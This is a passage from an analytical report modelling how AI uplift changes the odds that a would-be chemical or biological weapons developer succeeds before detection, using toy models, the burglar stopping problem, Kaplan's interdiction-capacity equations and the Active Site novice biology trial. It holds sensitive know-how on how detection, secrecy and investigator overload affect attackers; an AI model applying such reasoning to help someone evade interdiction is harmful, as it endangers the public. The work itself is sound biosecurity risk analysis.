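At a *d* of 10 percent, a tolerance of 41 percent allows five failures, since 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> is just under 0.41. A sixth would raise the risk to 47 percent. Both figures assume that every attempt fails. Because one of the five might succeed, the chance of interdiction before a success is lower, about 31 percent when *p* is 10 percent.

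This kind of budget depends on *d*. If *d* fell to 5 percent, the same tolerance would allow ten failures, and the chance of success would rise from 34 to 55 percent. If the budget stayed at five, the chance would rise only to 37 percent, so most of the increase comes from the additional attempts the actor is willing to make.

The actor's budget depends on the risk he believes he faces. Someone who thought *d* was 5 percent when it was really 10 percent would also plan on ten attempts. He would succeed 46 percent of the time and face interdiction 42 percent of the time. The interdiction risk is slightly higher than he was prepared to accept even if every attempt failed.

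### The burglar problem

Mathematicians have studied a similar decision about when to quit. The online textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* credits the "burglar problem" to Haggstrom (1966). A burglar plans a series of burglaries, each with the same chance of capture. If he is caught, he loses everything he has stolen and must retire. He must choose when to stop to maximize his expected fortune.

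The chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives the solution. Let *β* be the probability that he gets away with a burglary and *μ* the average haul. If he has already accumulated *S*, stopping leaves him with *S*, while one more burglary leaves him with *β*(*S* + *μ*) on average. He should stop as soon as *S* is at least as large as that, which happens when

*S* ≥ *βμ* / (1 − *β*)

If a burglar has a 90 percent chance of getting away and takes $1,000 each time, he should retire at $9,000, after nine burglaries. Even with this best possible plan he is usually caught, because his chance of getting through all nine is only 39 percent.

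The burglar can decide when to stop by looking only one burglary ahead, because his fortune never shrinks while he is free. Once it is large enough to make stopping worthwhile, it stays that way. *The Monotone Case Approach* (2017) shows that this rule can fail for a gang whose members run separate risks. If the police catch the member with the most loot, the gang has less left to lose and might do better to carry on. A weapons group looks more like another version in the same paper, in which the whole gang loses its goods when one member is caught.

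The burglar quits because each success gives him more to lose. A weapons developer needs only one success and has nothing comparable to lose along the way. Suppose the potter values a good pot at $500 and the loss of her kiln at $300, ignoring the cost of firing. Each attempt is then worth 0.1 × $500 − 0.09 × $300, or $23, on average, no matter how many times she has already failed. So if it made sense to start, she should continue until she either succeeds or loses the kiln.

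A fixed tolerance for accumulated risk is therefore hard to justify as a calculation, since the risks the actor has already survived are no reason to avoid the next one. It may still describe how people behave. A better reason to stop is that each failure is evidence that the method may not work. If the potter initially thought there was an even chance that her recipe could never work, ten failures should raise that chance to 74 percent. Her estimate of the chance that the next firing works would fall from 5 percent to 2.6 percent, while the danger from the owner stayed the same.

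An actor may also have an easier option. *The burglar problem with multiple options* (Chen and Ross, 2014) lets the burglar retire or choose among types of burglary that differ in their rewards and chances of success. Aum Shinrikyo made a similar choice when it switched to sarin. A model with a single weapon and a fixed budget would capture only the failure of the cult's biological work.

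## Detection risk that varies between people and builds up

So far, this report has assumed that the detection risk per attempt (*d*) is the same for every actor and doesn't change after a failure. Real risks differ from person to person and tend to rise as evidence accumulates. They also depend on how carefully the actor works and how busy investigators are. Each of these factors changes how much an actor gains by failing less often.

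### Some actors are harder to detect

Suppose half of all potters rent from owners who never visit, so their risk of losing the kiln after a failed firing (*d*) is zero. The other half rent from stricter owners and have a *d* of 20 percent. The average *d* is still 10 percent. With no limit on firings and a 10 percent chance of success per attempt (*p*), every potter in the first half eventually makes a good pot, as do 36 percent of the second half. Overall, 68 percent succeed, compared with 53 percent when everyone has a *d* of 10 percent.

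Lowering *d* from 10 percent to zero raises a potter's chance of success by 47 percentage points, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent lowers her chance by only 17, so the two halves don't cancel out. Any spread of risks around the same average has this effect if *p* is the same for everyone, so an analyst who uses the average *d* will understate how many people succeed.

AI also adds less when detection risk varies between actors. Doubling *p* to 20 percent raises the overall chance of success from 68 to 78 percent, a gain of 10 points, compared with 19 points if everyone has a *d* of 10 percent. The potters with absent owners would have succeeded anyway, so only the other half benefits.

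This split is extreme. If half the potters had a *d* of 5 percent and half 15 percent, the overall chance would be 56 percent, and doubling *p* would add 17 points, almost as much as when everyone has the same *d*. The differences therefore matter most if a large share of actors are close to undetectable. Aum Shinrikyo was arguably close to undetectable for several years because its religious status protected it.

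Limiting the number of firings also makes differences in *d* matter less. With ten firings each, doubling *p* raises the overall chance from 50 to 72 percent in the group split evenly between a *d* of zero and 20 percent, and from 46 to 69 percent when everyone has the same *d*. The gains are nearly equal because even a potter whom nobody checks can run out of firings, so a higher *p* helps her too.

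As attempts fail, the people still trying are increasingly those who are hard to detect. After five failures, about a third of the potters with strict owners still have their kilns (0.8<sup>5</sup>), while all of the others do. Three quarters of the remaining potters then have absent owners, and their average *d* has fallen from 10 percent to about 5 percent. After ten failures it is about 2 percent, although no individual potter has become harder to detect. So if historical records showed that long-running efforts rarely end in arrest, this would not prove that persistence makes people better at hiding.

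This also makes *d* harder to measure. An analyst who counted every failed firing and every lost kiln in the evenly split group would find one lost kiln for every 19 failures, or a *d* of about 5.3 percent. With that figure, the race formula gives the right overall chance of success, 68 percent, but it overstates the effect of doubling *p*, giving 83 percent when the true figure is 78. This is because potters with absent owners account for about three quarters of all the failures, so most of the failures that AI prevents would never have led to a lost kiln.

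Real records are less complete than this. Arrests reveal only people whom the authorities could detect, and nobody counts the failures of the rest.

### Evidence that adds up

A constant *d* suits clues that either lead to an arrest or have no effect. Many clues are too weak to act on alone but make the next one more convincing. This was true of the first clues in half of the foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied.

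Suppose police stop an effort after receiving three reports about it, and each failed attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing a report. The table compares this rule with a constant *d* of 10 percent. In the last column, each report goes at random to one of three offices that don't share information, and an office acts only when it has received three reports itself. All the figures are invented.

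| Failed attempts | Constant *d* of 10% | Three reports, shared | Three reports, not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 16% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 62% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 72% |

With shared reports, cutting the number of failures from ten to five lowers the chance of detection from 62 to 16 percent. Under constant risk, the same cut lowers it only from 65 to 41 percent. For an actor who would have failed four times, the chance of detection with shared reports is already only 8 percent, and halving the failures lowers it to zero. Under constant risk, halving them lowers it from 34 to 19 percent. Fewer failures therefore most benefit people who would otherwise have failed often enough to attract an investigation.

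With shared reports, *d* is zero for the first two failures and rises with each one after that. For someone the police have not yet stopped, it is about 3 percent at the third failure, 9 percent at the fifth and 17 percent at the tenth. The early loss of easily detected actors has the opposite effect on the overall detection rate, so records could show a steady rate even while each person's risk was rising.

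Connecting separate reports can make detection much more likely, even without new evidence. After ten failures, sharing raises the chance of detection from 20 to 62 percent. Sharing also changes which actors gain most from using AI to reduce failures. If the offices share nothing, cutting failures from twenty to ten lowers the chance of detection by 52 points, while cutting them from ten to five lowers it by only 18. If they share everything, the second cut lowers it more than the first. Good coordination therefore makes reliability more valuable to moderately unreliable actors. Japan's police were closer to sharing nothing in 1994, when forces in Kanagawa, Nagano and Yamanashi each held a different piece of the evidence about Aum.

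Reports can also come from sources other than failure, such as a worried friend or a recruit who declined. Suppose police already have two reports before the first attempt. One more would then be enough for detection, which gives the constant-risk model with a *d* of 30 percent. Technical help that cut failures from four to two would now lower the chance of detection from 76 to 51 percent, rather than from 8 percent to zero, so it would benefit someone already under suspicion far more.

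In practice, reports do not all count equally. A hospital's report of an unexplained injury would worry police more than a neighbour's complaint about a smell, and some reports would be enough on their own. Real efforts probably fall somewhere between the constant risk and the strict rule of three.

### The price of secrecy

Actors can lower their risk by being careful, but care usually slows the work. The potter in the earlier example has a 50 percent chance because she and the owner each need ten months on average. Precautions that halved both her rate of progress and the detection rate would leave her chance unchanged and make the race last twice as long. If she would give up after a year, the same precautions would lower her chance from 45 to 35 percent. Precautions help only if they reduce the detection rate by a larger proportion than the rate of progress, and someone with limited patience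 needs a larger difference between the two.

Past weapons programmes suggest that avoiding detection can make the work much harder. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) examines the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and that of Aum Shinrikyo. It argues that the main difficulty was acquiring and using knowledge rather than obtaining materials. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and by working with others who have it. A programme that needs to avoid detection tends to restrict this kind of contact.

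*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, describes several examples of secrecy hindering weapons programmes. The Soviet programme had to operate covertly because it continued after the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and according to the book this raised its costs and harmed its scientific results. Covert programmes chose people for their loyalty rather than their competence, and organised the work badly to avoid detection. Aum lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for security reasons. In terms of the race, such precautions reduce *p* as well as the number of attempts.

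Small programmes do not seem to escape the problem. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to bioweapons* that organisational and social factors constrained those of South Africa and Aum much as they did larger ones, and that secrecy made it still harder for knowledge to spread.

The effect of secrecy is hard to isolate, though. The American programme ran for almost three decades without producing a biological weapon that suited the military's needs, and the book attributes this to poor coordination and low priority rather than fear of discovery. Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, also complains that the book never defines success precisely. He points out that an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. At the time, the Soviet Union was still years away from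 what the book would count as large-scale testing of an anthrax weapon. Slow progress towards a military weapon is therefore weak evidence that a programme could not cause mass casualties.

Nuclear programmes show a similar trade-off between speed and secrecy. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* covers *Seeking the Bomb*, a book in which the political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes "sprinters", which build weapons as quickly as they can, from "hiders", which work in secret. Other countries proceed under the protection of a powerful ally, or develop some of the technology without committing to a weapon. Narang says that most hiders are caught, including Libya, Iraq and Syria. Syria was within weeks of finishing a reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. Narang considers South Africa the only hider to have succeeded.

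Narang also said in an MIT News profile, *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (Dizikes, 2017), that hiding a programme makes it less efficient and gives other countries time to detect it. Secrecy can cause delays even when nobody is about to intervene. Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project, found that India could not deliver nuclear weapons reliably until 1994–95, partly because secrecy had kept the people involved from sharing information and coordinating their work.

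The hiders' poor record does not prove that hiding lowers a country's chances. A review of Narang's book from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2024) describes hiding as the only option for pariah states. These are the countries that others are most determined to stop, and they might have done even worse by working openly. Secrecy does not always prevent invention, either. Joseph and Poznansky, in *Secret Innovation*, point out that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites and the internet, though those teams had a government's money and protection and did not have to fear arrest if someone noticed a failure.

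If caution does lower *p*, the people who are hardest to detect may not be the most likely to succeed. Suppose that careful potters have a *d* of zero and a *p* of 5 percent, while careless ones have a *d* of 20 percent and a *p* of 15 percent. With ten firings each, 40 percent of the careful potters and 46 percent of the careless ones succeed. If AI doubled *p* for both groups, these figures would rise to 65 and 68 percent. The careful potters gain slightly more, and their gain is entirely technical because they face no risk of detection.

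*Barriers to Bioweapons* appeared before AI systems could advise someone on a failed experiment. If such advice can replace some of what people learn from colleagues, secrecy hinders the work less, because fewer people need to know about it. An actor could then use AI to be more careful rather than faster. Tacit skills that require watching and practising alongside an expert would limit this effect.

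### A limited number of investigators

The detection rate also depends on how much else the authorities have to do. In the example from Kaplan with 30 undercover agents and 100 new plots a year, an agent who detects a plot stays with it until the authorities stop it, which takes three months on average, and cannot look for others in the meantime. (The average of one year to complete a plot is close to the nine months that he later estimated for jihadist plots in the United States, according to CISAC's *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots* (2012).)

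Let *x* be the number of undetected plots in progress and *y* the number of busy agents. Undetected plots turn into attacks at a rate of one a year each, each free agent detects any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, and busy agents each complete four interdictions a year. When the numbers are steady, two equations hold:

100 = *x* + 4*y*

0.1 × *x* × (30 − *y*) = 4*y*

In the first equation, new plots equal attacks plus interdictions. In the second, agents detect plots as fast as they finish with earlier ones. The solution is 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents, which gives 40 attacks and 60 interdictions a year.

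The first row of the table is Kaplan's example. The others are not his results, but come from solving his equations with different figures.

| Situation | Free agents | Share of plots interdicted | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's example | 15 | 60% | 40 |
| Plots take half as long | 18 | 48% | 52 |
| Twice as many plots | 8 | 44% | 112 |
| Both of these changes | 12 | 37% | 126 |
| Interdiction takes half as long | 21 | 68% | 32 |
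| Twice as many agents | 40 | 80% | 20 |

Faster plots leave more agents free to search, which offsets part of the plotters' advantage. Doubling the number of plots leaves fewer agents free. They detect more plots in total, so 22 of the 30 agents are busy at any time, and the detection rate for each undetected plot falls from 1.5 to about 0.8 a year. Interdictions rise from 60 to 88 a year, but attacks nearly triple. Even if the agents never had to search, they could stop at most 120 plots a year.

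Each plotter therefore benefits when other people are plotting. If AI led more people to attempt ordinary attacks, and the same investigators handled every kind of plot, someone developing a chemical or biological weapon would be harder to detect, even though their attempts would fail just as often. An estimate of uplift for a single actor would omit this effect.

The share of plots interdicted depends only on the ratio of the detection rate per agent to the pace of plots, so halving the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the pace. Precautions that halve both leave that share at 60 percent, just as they left the potter's chance at 50 percent when she had no time limit.

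Each additional agent helps less than the one before, as Kaplan shows in slides on the model. In his example, the first 30 agents stop 60 percent of plots. The equations imply that another 30 would raise this to 80 percent, and 30 more to 87 percent.

The model describes a steady state, and investigators may be slow to recognise a change. Kaplan simulated a sudden rise from 100 to 150 new plots a year. An agency that counted the attacks and detected plots over the following year would estimate about 125 new plots, because many of the extra plots would still be under way and undetected. It would expect about 56 undetected plots at the end of the year, but the true average would be between 64 and 65.

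Undercover agents can also find groups that recruit more easily than people who work alone, so the model's detection rates may not apply to a solitary weapons developer. Limited capacity still matters in such cases because someone has to follow up tips, such as a neighbour's complaint.

### False leads

Most leads that investigators follow up turn out to be harmless. Kaplan cites a Justice Department audit of the FBI, which documented about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007, or about 2,600 a month. The overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism, but somebody still had to check many of them.

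If a free agent in the model picks up a false lead every three months on average and needs three months to dismiss it, the effective detection rate halves and the share of plots interdicted falls from 60 to 48 percent. Halving the duration of plots lowers the share by the same amount.

Kaplan illustrates the problem with suicide bombings against Israelis from 2000 to 2007, when an average of 19 attacks a year succeeded and the authorities stopped about 66. The number of undercover teams is secret, so he assumes there were 50 and that only a tenth of the suspected plots they resolved were real. On these assumptions, about 37 teams are occupied with false leads at any time and four with real plots, which leaves nine to search. If there were no false leads, his equations imply that the authorities would stop 95 percent of attacks instead of 78 percent, and four or five a year would succeed.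 The exact figures depend on guesses, but false leads could plausibly matter more than the number of teams.

False leads also help explain why police might wait for three reports before they act. Suppose that 10,000 innocent people each do ten things in a year that could look suspicious, and that each of these has a 2 percent chance of prompting a report. Police would investigate about 1,800 of these people if they acted on a single report, but only about nine if they waited for three. However, by waiting they would also never investigate someone who fails only twice at making a weapon.

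## Whether AI helps more through exposure or technical success

If *p* and *d* are constant, AI that prevents failed attempts helps actors who can make only a few attempts mainly by making technical success more likely, and helps those who can make many mainly by reducing their exposure. How much each effect contributes also depends on how an analyst divides the credit between them, because several reasonable methods give different results.

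### Splitting the gain in two

Let *N* be the attempt on which success would come if the potter kept going and nobody interfered. (In the usual risk formula, *N* meant the number of attacks instead.) The technical factor is the probability that this attempt falls within her budget:

*T* = Pr(*N* ≤ *n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

To reach attempt *N*, she must keep her kiln through *N* − 1 failures, which has probability (1 − *d*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup>. The survival factor *S* is the average of this probability over cases where *N* is at most *n*.

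Suppose the potter can fire at most twice, with *p* and *d* both at 10 percent. The first firing works with probability 0.1, and there is no earlier failure to survive. The second would bring her first success with probability 0.09, but she has a 0.9 chance of still having the kiln. *T* is therefore 0.19. *S* is (0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.9) / 0.19, or about 0.95, so *T* × *S* is 0.181. Adding up the first two firings of the race gives the same total.

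*P* is the product of *T* and *S*, so their proportional changes multiply. For a potter with ten firings, AI that doubles *p* to 20 percent multiplies *T* by 1.37 and *S* by 1.085, raising her chance of success by a factor of 1.49. Taking logarithms splits this gain exactly into a sum, 0.315 + 0.082 = 0.397. The exposure share is 0.082 / 0.397, or 21 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for other budgets. Each cell shows the value without AI and then with it.

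| Attempt budget (*n*) | Technical factor (*T*) | Survival factor (*S*) | Chance of success (*P*) | Exposure share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 10% → 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% → 67% | 84% → 86% | 34% → 58% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 65% → 89% | 71% → 77% | 46% → 69% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% → 99% | 59% → 72% | 52% → 71% | 63% |
| No limit | 100% → 100% | 53% → 71% | 53% → 71% | 100% |

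The first and last rows are the extremes. A single firing has no earlier failures to survive, and unlimited firings would eventually produce a good pot if the owner never checked. The exposure share is still small at five firings because anyone who succeeds within five has failed at most four times. Among these potters, AI lowers the average number of failures before success only from 1.8 to 1.6. With twenty firings the average falls from 6.2 to 3.8, and with no limit from 9 to 4.

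Seventeen firings is the smallest number at which exposure accounts for more than half of the gain. With that many firings, the potter would have an 83 percent chance of success without AI if nobody checked. So in this example, exposure accounts for most of the gain only for people who would probably have managed the technical work unaided.

Whether a budget counts as large depends on *p*. If only one firing in a hundred worked and AI doubled that to two, the exposure share for ten firings would be about 1 percent instead of 21. A higher *d* raises the share. With ten firings and the original values of *p*, the share is 3 percent when *d* is 1 percent, 12 percent when *d* is 5 percent, and 33 percent when *d* is 20 percent.

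An extreme value of *d* reveals a weakness in this method. If the potter lost her kiln after any failure, only her first firing would matter, and AI would raise her chance of success from 10 to 20 percent whatever her budget. But the exposure share would be zero for a budget of one firing, 55 percent for a budget of ten, and 100 percent with no limit. The share would vary only because the budget determines how many times she would have fired if there had been no owner.

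### Switching detection off

We can also calculate how much AI would add if *d* were zero. With five firings, doubling *p* adds 26 percentage points without detection and 23 when *d* is 10 percent, so detection slightly reduces the benefit of AI. With twenty firings, the gain is 11 points without detection and 19 with it. With fifty, the gain is only about half a point without detection but still 19 with it. Almost everyone who can fire fifty times eventually succeeds if the owner never checks, so nearly all of the benefit of AI at fifty firings depends on the risk of detection.

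Medical statisticians have a similar problem with competing events, which make the outcome of interest impossible. Someone who dies of heart disease, for example, cannot later die of prostate cancer. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a treatment's total effect, which is its effect when competing events can still occur, from its direct effect, which is the effect it would have if they were eliminated. The potter's competing event is losing the kiln. With five firings, the total effect of AI is 23 points and the direct effect is 26.

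A total effect can mislead if the treatment also changes the competing event. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group. In the treatment group, 100 die of prostate cancer and 150 of other causes, while in the placebo group, 200 die of prostate cancer and 50 of other causes. The treatment may reduce prostate cancer deaths only because it kills some patients in other ways first. Young and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the effect on the competing event.

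For a potter with ten firings, AI lowers the chance of losing the kiln from 42 to 28 percent and the chance of using all ten firings without success from 12 to 4 percent. Fewer lost kilns therefore account for 14.1 of the 22.5 percentage points that AI adds to her chance of success, or 63 percent. The logarithmic split put the exposure share at only 21 percent. The two differ because more than half of the potters who lose their kilns would have failed all ten firings anyway. Counting outcomes attributes these potters' failures to detection, while the logarithmic split attributes them to technical difficulty.

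*Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* notes that imagining a world without a competing event is often impossible or scientifically uninformative. A world without detection is easier to imagine than one without death, since a laboratory trial with volunteers comes close. But a real weapons developer who knew that nobody was looking would probably work more openly, get more help and keep trying for longer. Removing detection would then change *p* and *n* as well as *d*.

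Estimating the direct effect from real cases would be harder still, because it requires data on everything that influences both the outcome and the competing event. Caution is one example, since it slows the work and makes detection less likely. Police files are unlikely to show how cautious undetected people were.

Stensrud and colleagues propose a different comparison that leaves the competing event in place. They imagine splitting the treatment into two components, one that directly affects only the outcome and one that directly affects only the competing event. For example, an oestrogen drug for prostate cancer is thought to slow the cancer by suppressing testosterone and to cause heart deaths by promoting clotting. This split is realistic because other treatments stop testosterone production without the added risk to the heart.

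For the potter, this method counts the whole gain as technical, whatever her budget. AI that doubles *p* makes each firing more likely to succeed but leaves the danger from any given failure unchanged, so it does not act directly on detection. With unlimited firings, the logarithmic split attributes the same gain entirely to exposure. The disagreement is about whether preventing a failure counts as a technical improvement or as a reduction in exposure, which data cannot settle.

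AI might also change *d*. If better advice made failures rarer and the remaining ones less noticeable, the two components would be hard to separate even in theory. Stensrud and colleagues face this difficulty with statins, since lower cholesterol may reduce both deaths and dementia. To separate the two effects, they imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small blood vessels of the brain.

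### When fear of detection sets the budget

The logarithmic split treats the attempt budget as fixed, but detection may be the reason for the budget. Suppose the potter has plenty of money and patience and stops after five failures only because she considers a sixth attempt too risky. The table attributes 95.5 percent of her gain from AI to technical success. But if the owner never checked, she would keep firing until she succeeded, with or without AI, so AI would add nothing to her chance of success. The whole gain of 23 points therefore depends on detection limiting her attempts.

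In practice, more than one limit may apply. If fear stops the potter at five firings but she has enough money for twenty, she could do all twenty once the owner was gone. AI would then add 11 points, compared with 23 when fear limits her to five.

There is some evidence that offenders do limit themselves in this way, which criminologists call restrictive deterrence. *Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) brings together qualitative research on offenders who reduce their risk by offending less often, less seriously or for a shorter time, or by changing where, when or how they offend. A weapons developer may not behave like other offenders, but Aum Shinrikyo responded in this way when it decided to dismantle its facilities in 1990.

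AI could also change how many attempts a fearful actor will make. Suppose the potter will accept at most a 31 percent chance of losing the kiln before she succeeds. Without AI, she can plan at most five firings, because a sixth would raise that chance to 34 percent. With AI, her chance of losing the kiln never exceeds 29 percent however long she continues, so she has no reason to stop. Her chance of success rises from 34 to 71 percent.

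*T* rises from 41 to 100 percent, while *S* falls from 84 to 71 percent because some of her successes now come after many failures. In the logarithmic split, the technical share is therefore 122 percent and the exposure share is minus 22 percent. But she made the extra attempts because the risk of interdiction per successful pot was lower, so the negative share is not evidence that exposure did not matter.

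### Shapley attribution

The logarithmic split divides a proportional gain. When the same gain is measured in percentage points, the split depends on which factor the analyst changes first. For a potter with seventeen firings, AI adds 20 points. Exposure accounts for 56 percent of this gain if the analyst raises *T* before *S*, but 47 percent if *S* comes first, so the order determines which effect is larger.

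The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Here it gives exposure 52 percent, almost exactly what the logarithmic split gives. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is the only method with four convenient properties. The contributions add up to the total, they do not depend on the order of the factors, a factor that never affects the outcome gets no credit, and if several outcomes are added together, a factor's contribution to the sum equals the sum of its contributions to each outcome.

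When two factors work only in combination, the Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. This convention is reasonable, but it doesn't show which factor would be easier to change or which came first.

Averaging can also hide disagreement between results. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) finds that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion about why groups differ. With two possible references, the Shapley value is the average of the two results. A share of 52 percent could mean that both results were 52 percent, or that one was 4 percent and the other 100, so it is better to report both alongside the average.

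Murray and colleagues used Shapley attribution in their 2025 models of cyberattacks to find out which factors drive the increase in risk from AI. They applied it to the logarithm of total risk, and because their model multiplies its factors, each factor's contribution is the logarithm of its proportional change. To compare scenarios, they divided each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions. Applied to *T* and *S*, their method would give the same shares as the table above.

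Their models have no survival factor, however, so if AI only doubled the potter's *p*, using their factors would attribute the whole effect to the probability of success. Using *p* and *d* as the factors would give the same result, because *d* would not have changed.

The cyber models account for detection indirectly, through a smaller increase in the number of attempts per actor. That number was not the largest driver of the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. Most of the estimates came from a language model playing the part of various experts, and the reasons it gave included the greater risk of detection by law enforcement and practical limits such as a lack of infrastructure. A reader who saw only how much each factor contributed to the change in risk could easily conclude that detection played no part.

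Shapley attribution is more useful when AI changes more than one input. If AI doubled *p* and halved *d* for a potter with unlimited firings, her chance of success would rise by about 31 points, from 53 to 83 percent. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could be applied would attribute 17 of these points to *p* and 14 to *d*. But the 17 points for *p* would still include the benefit of having fewer failures for the owner to discover.

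### People who could never succeed without AI

These calculations assume that the actor's method sometimes works. Many people who would like to make a weapon probably have no realistic chance, however often they try. AI would have to give them a working method before reduced exposure could help them, because avoiding detection for a hundred attempts makes no difference if none of them can work.

Concern about AI and biological weapons is largely about people who want to cause harm but lack the means. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, observes that most people do not want to commit terrorism. The article adds that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological weapon, and that AI could narrow this gap.

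The companies' safety thresholds have a similar focus. Anterola and colleagues quote lower thresholds from Anthropic and OpenAI that concern people with little expertise, and one from Google DeepMind that concerns actors with low to medium resources. Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds that cover help for experts, who are more likely to already have a method that sometimes works.

Righetti models AI mainly as increasing the number of capable people. In his main scenario, AI raises the share of people with a technical bachelor's degree who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which he equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Most of the new risk in such a scenario comes from people who would otherwise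 have failed, rather than been arrested.

The logarithmic split doesn't work for someone who starts with no chance of success. If AI raises a potter's *p* from zero to 10 percent, her chance of success within ten firings rises from zero to 46 percent. The proportional increase is infinite, and her survival factor without AI is undefined because there are no successes to average over. Detection still matters, since she would have a 65 percent chance if the owner never checked, but it only reduces a gain that comes from technical improvement.

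Even a few such people can change the result for a whole population. Suppose 20 of 100 potters have a *p* of 10 percent and the other 80 have recipes that can never work. All 100 can fire without limit, and *d* is 10 percent. Without AI, between 10 and 11 of them succeed on average. If AI doubles *p* for the 20 capable potters, about 14 succeed, and the exposure share is 100 percent. If AI also gives 10 of the other 80 a recipe with a *p* of 10 percent, about 5 more succeed. For the whole group, *T* rises from 20 to 30 percent and the exposure share falls to 35 percent.

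It may be impossible to tell whether someone could never succeed or would succeed only very rarely, but the difference seldom matters. If a potter's *p* rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, the exposure share would be about 2 percent for ten firings and 100 percent for unlimited firings. But at the original rate she would need a thousand firings on average to succeed once, which is more than almost anyone would attempt.

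AI might also not help some of these people at all. Some stages in Anterola and colleagues' chain for biological attacks depend more on materials and practical skill than on information. Someone who cannot complete a necessary stage has a *T* of zero, even if AI perfects all the others. Such people may still fail repeatedly at the stages they attempt, and attract the authorities' attention, without ever being close to having a weapon. Anterola and colleagues caution that automated laboratories and biological design tools are already lowering some of these practical barriers.

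Exposure is more likely to be the larger effect among people with some relevant skill, who could succeed without AI but would need many attempts. This is unlikely for novices, unless AI mostly helps those who would eventually have succeeded without it.

### What an estimate would need

To say which effect is larger, an analyst would need to know how many of the people who try could ever succeed, with and without AI. For those who could, the analyst would also need *p* per attempt in both cases. A trial that records only whether participants finished in time cannot show *p*, because a participant could have finished through one reliable attempt or many unreliable ones.

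The size of the attempt budget and the reason for it also matter. A budget of five attempts supports the technical explanation if it comes from a shortage of money, but the exposure explanation if it comes from fear of arrest. Interviews or seized messages might reveal the reason in individual cases, but the number of attempts alone would not.

Detection risk that does not come from failures makes the gain from AI smaller without changing the share that comes from reduced exposure. For example, if there is a 30 percent chance that a friend tells the owner about the kiln before the first firing, the potter's chance of success is multiplied by 0.7 with or without AI. With ten firings, the gain from AI falls from 23 to 16 percentage points, but the share from reduced exposure stays at 21 percent.

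AI may change several of these quantities together. A publication from Harvard's Belfer Center lists expertise, time, cost and iterations among the requirements for making a biological weapon that AI tools could reduce. Needing less expertise raises *p*, lower costs raise *n*, and fewer iterations mean fewer failures for others to notice. Saving time reduces exposure if the actor stops sooner, but an actor who uses the time for more attempts may be as exposed as before.

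Some decisions do not require dividing AI's effect between exposure and technical success. An AI company estimating how much its model increases the risk needs only the chance of success with and without the model. A government considering better detection needs to know how much a higher *d* would reduce the chance of success. For a potter with ten firings, doubling *d* from 10 to 20 percent lowers that chance from 46 to 34 percent without AI, and from 69 to 55 percent with it. Better detection prevents slightly more successes among potters who use AI, even though the logarithmic split attributes most of AI's benefit to technical success.

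## What laboratory trials show about AI and failed attempts

Separating the two effects requires knowing how often people fail with and without AI, which laboratory trials measure most directly. In the largest trial so far, people with AI needed fewer attempts at two of five tasks but were no more likely to complete the core work. The trial's attempt counts are also harder to interpret than they look.

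### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used low-risk materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

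The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group laboratory techniques, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

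The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

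With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five tasks in one statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it, but probably not with a much larger increase. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

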